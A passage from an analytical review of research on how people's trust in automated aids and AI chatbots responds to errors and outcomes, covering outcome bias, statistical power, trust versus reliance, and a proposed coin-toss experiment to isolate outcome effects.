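Whether the adviser is a machine may also matter. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss hard reasoning questions with either a chatbot or another participant. The adviser argued for the right answer in either all or half of the first four conversations, and people learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, people agreed 90% of the time with chatbots that had always been right, compared with 55% for those that had been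 right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its record a better guide to its future performance. Human advisers may also have explained even their correct answers badly. If the first explanation is correct, people should adjust their trust more in response to an aid's results than to a person's, even without any bias.

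### When participants sort themselves

Baron and Hershey controlled the outcome, deciding whether the patient lived, but in the 2021 experiment participants' own choices helped determine the performance pattern on each trial. Anything that influenced those choices could therefore look like an effect of the pattern. Earlier trust is an obvious candidate, because people who trust the aid more are more likely to take its advice, and their trust also has more room to drop when the advice is wrong.

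Suppose a participant ignores how trials end. Each time the aid errs, she lowers her trust by one fifteenth, which is 5.3 points if her trust was 80 and 3.3 points if it was 50. The aid contradicts her correct answer eight times, four at each level of trust. She gives in to it three times when her trust is 80 and once when it is 50.

| What she did | Errors when trust was 80 | Errors when trust was 50 | Average fall in trust |
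|---|---|---|---|
| Took the bad advice | 3 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Rejected the bad advice | 1 | 3 | 3.8 |

Her trust seems to fall one point further when the task ends badly, which is most of the 1.3-point difference that Yang and colleagues found. But this example only works if her trust varies by 30 points during the session, which is probably more than most people's trust varies with a stable aid.

Yang and colleagues compared each participant's average for one pattern with the same person's average for the other. The result therefore can't be explained by lasting differences between trusting and sceptical people, though changes within a session might explain it. The researchers could check this by comparing errors that participants followed with errors they rejected at similar levels of trust, because the data include each participant's trust rating from just before almost every error.

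The comparison also covers only 53 of the 75 participants. It leaves out people who always gave in to bad advice that contradicted a right answer, and people who never did. The trust of those who always gave in would cause the most concern in practice.

### What the ratings measure

Yang and colleagues measured trust in three ways. Among people with the 80% reliable aid, the single rating after the last trial averaged 73.8, slightly below the aid's reliability. Two longer questionnaires at the end of the session, apparently also scored out of 100, averaged 54.1 and 55.9, far below the aid's reliability. All three measures were higher for more reliable aids, but they can't show whether people trusted any of the aids too little.

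The upper limit of the rating scale may also have helped to hide an outcome effect after right advice. In the 90% group, the last rating averaged 81.6 with a standard deviation of 15.0, so some participants were probably close to 100 and could hardly raise their rating after right advice, however the trial ended.

The sample was typical of the field but small for effects of this size. Laboratory studies in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues averaged 72 participants. With the 53 people in the outcome comparison, a test has a little over a 70% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.36, the size that Yang and colleagues reported. An observed effect below about d = 0.28 would not have been significant. Because significant results from small samples tend to be overestimates, the true difference may well be less than 1.3 points.

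The stakes were low too. The bonus could vary by $4 over 40 trials, or about 10 cents per trial if every answer counted equally. Baron and Hershey's students had nothing to lose, but they were imagining a death. Larger losses might make people angrier with an aid after a bad outcome, or more careful about judging it fairly. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, so we can learn little from that literature about how trust changes when the harm is real.

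Much of the trial-by-trial evidence, including the pharmacy studies of 2025 and 2026, also comes from X. Jessie Yang's research group, so any flaw in the group's methods could affect all of it. Having another laboratory repeat the 2021 outcome comparison would therefore be especially valuable.

### From ratings to behaviour

A small distortion in trust matters in practice mainly if it changes what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators. In four sessions of about five minutes each, the aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their trust ratings after each session nor their general readiness to trust technology predicted how long they left the automation on. They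 also did not use the 90% reliable automation more than the 70% reliable automation.

By contrast, *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of .425 between people's trust in the AI and how often they followed its recommendations. A simple correlation among 17 people must reach about .48 to be significant, so Ranes and colleagues could have missed a relationship this strong, although measuring each aviator several times would have made it easier to detect. The fact-checking study also reports a negative correlation within each of three explanation conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall.

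If the .425 figure is right and applies to the picture-recognition task, a 1.3-point difference in trust would go with a difference in reliance of only 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, because final trust ratings had standard deviations of 15 to 26 points. A correlation also doesn't show that changing someone's trust would change their reliance.

Even a change in reliance could be good or bad. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. They argue that neither trust ratings nor counts of how often people agree with an aid can show this. A person who follows every recommendation from a good aid will usually do well even if they can't recognise its errors. If a bad outcome makes that person check the next recommendation, lower trust could improve their decisions.

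### Do small distortions add up?

Trust can follow differences in reliability without matching reliability exactly. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people's estimates follow differences in reliability, from calibration, which is how closely they match it. In the 2021 experiment, trust was clearly sensitive to reliability. Each extra percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.32 more points of trust at the end of the session, after adjusting for participants' general readiness to trust machines.

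An outcome effect of 1.3 points could leave average trust unchanged. Suppose an error should lower trust by about 4.4 points. Someone who loses 5.0 points after following bad advice and 3.7 after rejecting it overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. The distortions cancel if the two cases are equally common.

If the correct fall is 3.7 points, all the distortion is downwards and can accumulate, but it also fades. A learner might, for example, move her trust one eighteenth of the way towards 100 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. An extra fall of 1.3 points would then leave more room for later successes to raise her trust, and half of it would disappear within about 12 trials. Even if the aid misled her on one trial in ten, her trust would be only about 2.3 points too low on average.

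When failures are rare, harmful and harmless outcomes have less chance to average out. With an aid that is right 99.5% of the time, a user has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in 100 uses and a 30% chance of seeing exactly one. Two people who each see one error may form different opinions of the same aid because only one of them was harmed. If the harmed user stops using the aid, she won't see the successes that would restore her trust. The other user may dismiss the only warning she has had and keep trusting the aid too much.

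### Noticing that an aid has got worse

People often need many trials to notice a decline in an aid's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first trained with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. They then completed 100 more trials, for which the aid's reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and pressed a button if they thought it had dropped.

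Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop would lead to a report half the time. Within 40 trials, it was about 10 points for both aids. Within 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 for the 90% aid.

People were more willing to report a decline in the less reliable aid, whether or not it had got worse, which could explain this result without a good record making them slow to notice a decline. Under the fitted model, when reliability had not changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline in the 75% aid within 100 trials, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. Reports also increased more steeply with the size of the drop for the 90% aid, so people were, if anything, better at telling a real decline from chance with that aid.

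Outcome bias could make a decline in an aid's reliability harder to notice. If reliability drops from 90% to 80%, the expected number of errors in 50 trials rises from 5 to 10, an increase of about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the error count at 90%. If half of the errors cause harm and someone counts only those, the expected count rises from 2.5 to 5, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Outcome bias in the 2021 experiment was much weaker than this, since participants still lost a good deal of trust after errors they rejected.

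### Similar trust, different behaviour

A single opinion of an aid may also be too crude to guide how people use it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts. But people followed the aid's alarms more often when it was prone to misses, and relied more on the absence of an alarm when it was prone to false alarms.

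These differences make sense. Suppose 20 of 100 situations involve a real risk of collision. One aid misses 10 of them and gives no false alarms, while another catches all 20 but gives 10 false alarms. Both are right 90% of the time. All of the first aid's alarms are real, compared with two thirds of the second's. But there is a risk in 11% of the situations where the first aid is silent, and in none where the second is. A user can correctly believe that the aids are equally reliable, trust them equally, and still use them differently.

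In the 2025 pharmacy study, misses lowered trust more than false alarms did. Jackson and colleagues found no such difference when both errors were equally noticeable, so the pharmacists may have reacted partly to how noticeable the misses were. They may also have reacted to the harm a wrongly filled bottle can do.

People can also trust a good aid but use it too little. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether a school should close because of snow. Their forecasting aid was 70% or 90% reliable. People with the more reliable aid trusted it more, depended on it more and made more accurate decisions, but they tended to depend on it less than they should have. Short also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, who found that increasing an aid's reliability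 affected trust about twice as much as it affected dependence.

A lack of feedback may harm calibration far more than outcome bias does. In other experiments by Jones and colleagues, helpful chatbots always argued for the right answer and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. When people received feedback, the helpful chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. People in a preliminary study got only 47% of the questions right when choosing between two answers, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice unaided. Most real aids also differ far less in accuracy than these chatbots did.

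### An experiment to separate the explanations

To isolate outcome bias, an experiment needs luck to affect how a trial ends without revealing anything about the aid. Short's snow forecast task comes close. In it, the school should close if at least six inches fall. Suppose the aid predicts four inches and the user keeps the school open. Her decision is right if two inches fall and wrong if six do, although the forecast is off by two inches either way. If her trust falls further after six inches than after two, that could be outcome bias. But she might also have good reason to consider underestimates worse than overestimates when planning for snow.

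A picture-recognition task could avoid this difficulty by using three independent random draws on every trial:

1. The participant chooses a picture and rates their confidence.
2. The computer randomly determines whether the aid's advice is right, using a fixed reliability that participants don't know, and displays the advice.
3. A coin toss decides whether the aid's answer or the participant's own answer counts as final.
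4. The screen displays the right answer, whether the aid was right and whose answer counted.
5. A second coin toss decides whether money is at stake. If it is, a right final answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $2. Otherwise, nothing happens.
6. The participant rates their trust, estimates how often the aid is right and says how much they expect it to help in future.

Participants would know the rules and the odds of both coin tosses. The most useful trials would be those where the participant was right and the aid was wrong. The table gives illustrative falls in trust on these trials, based on the size of the effect in the 2021 experiment.

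| If people respond to... | Aid's answer counts, $2 lost | Aid's answer counts, no money at stake | Own answer counts, $2 won | Own answer counts, no money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's accuracy only | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| The aid spoiling a right answer | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Winning or losing money | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Earlier trust could not produce these differences, because it does not affect either coin toss. A sensible change in how much help participants expect could not produce them either, because the tosses give no information about how well a participant will catch future errors. If losing money lowered trust but not the estimate of how often the aid is right, the outcome would have changed people's attitude without distorting their belief about the aid's accuracy. If both fell, people would be treating bad luck as evidence that the aid is poor.

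The researchers could test whether any of this affects behaviour by letting participants choose freely on some later trials and measuring how often they follow the aid. They would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a within-participant difference of d = 0.2. They can't randomise whether a participant's first answer is right, so to test for a contrast effect they would still have to compare people who saw the same pair of pictures.

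Letting a coin choose the final answer also removes some of the user's responsibility, which makes participants more like Baron and Hershey's bystanders. To test whether responsibility matters, the researchers could randomly assign a second group to make all their own final choices, with the same draw for money. The draw would still be random on trials where people in this group followed wrong advice. If losing money lowered their trust more than it lowered the coin-toss group's, responsibility would be a likely reason, though the researchers would have to allow for differences in which errors people chose to follow.
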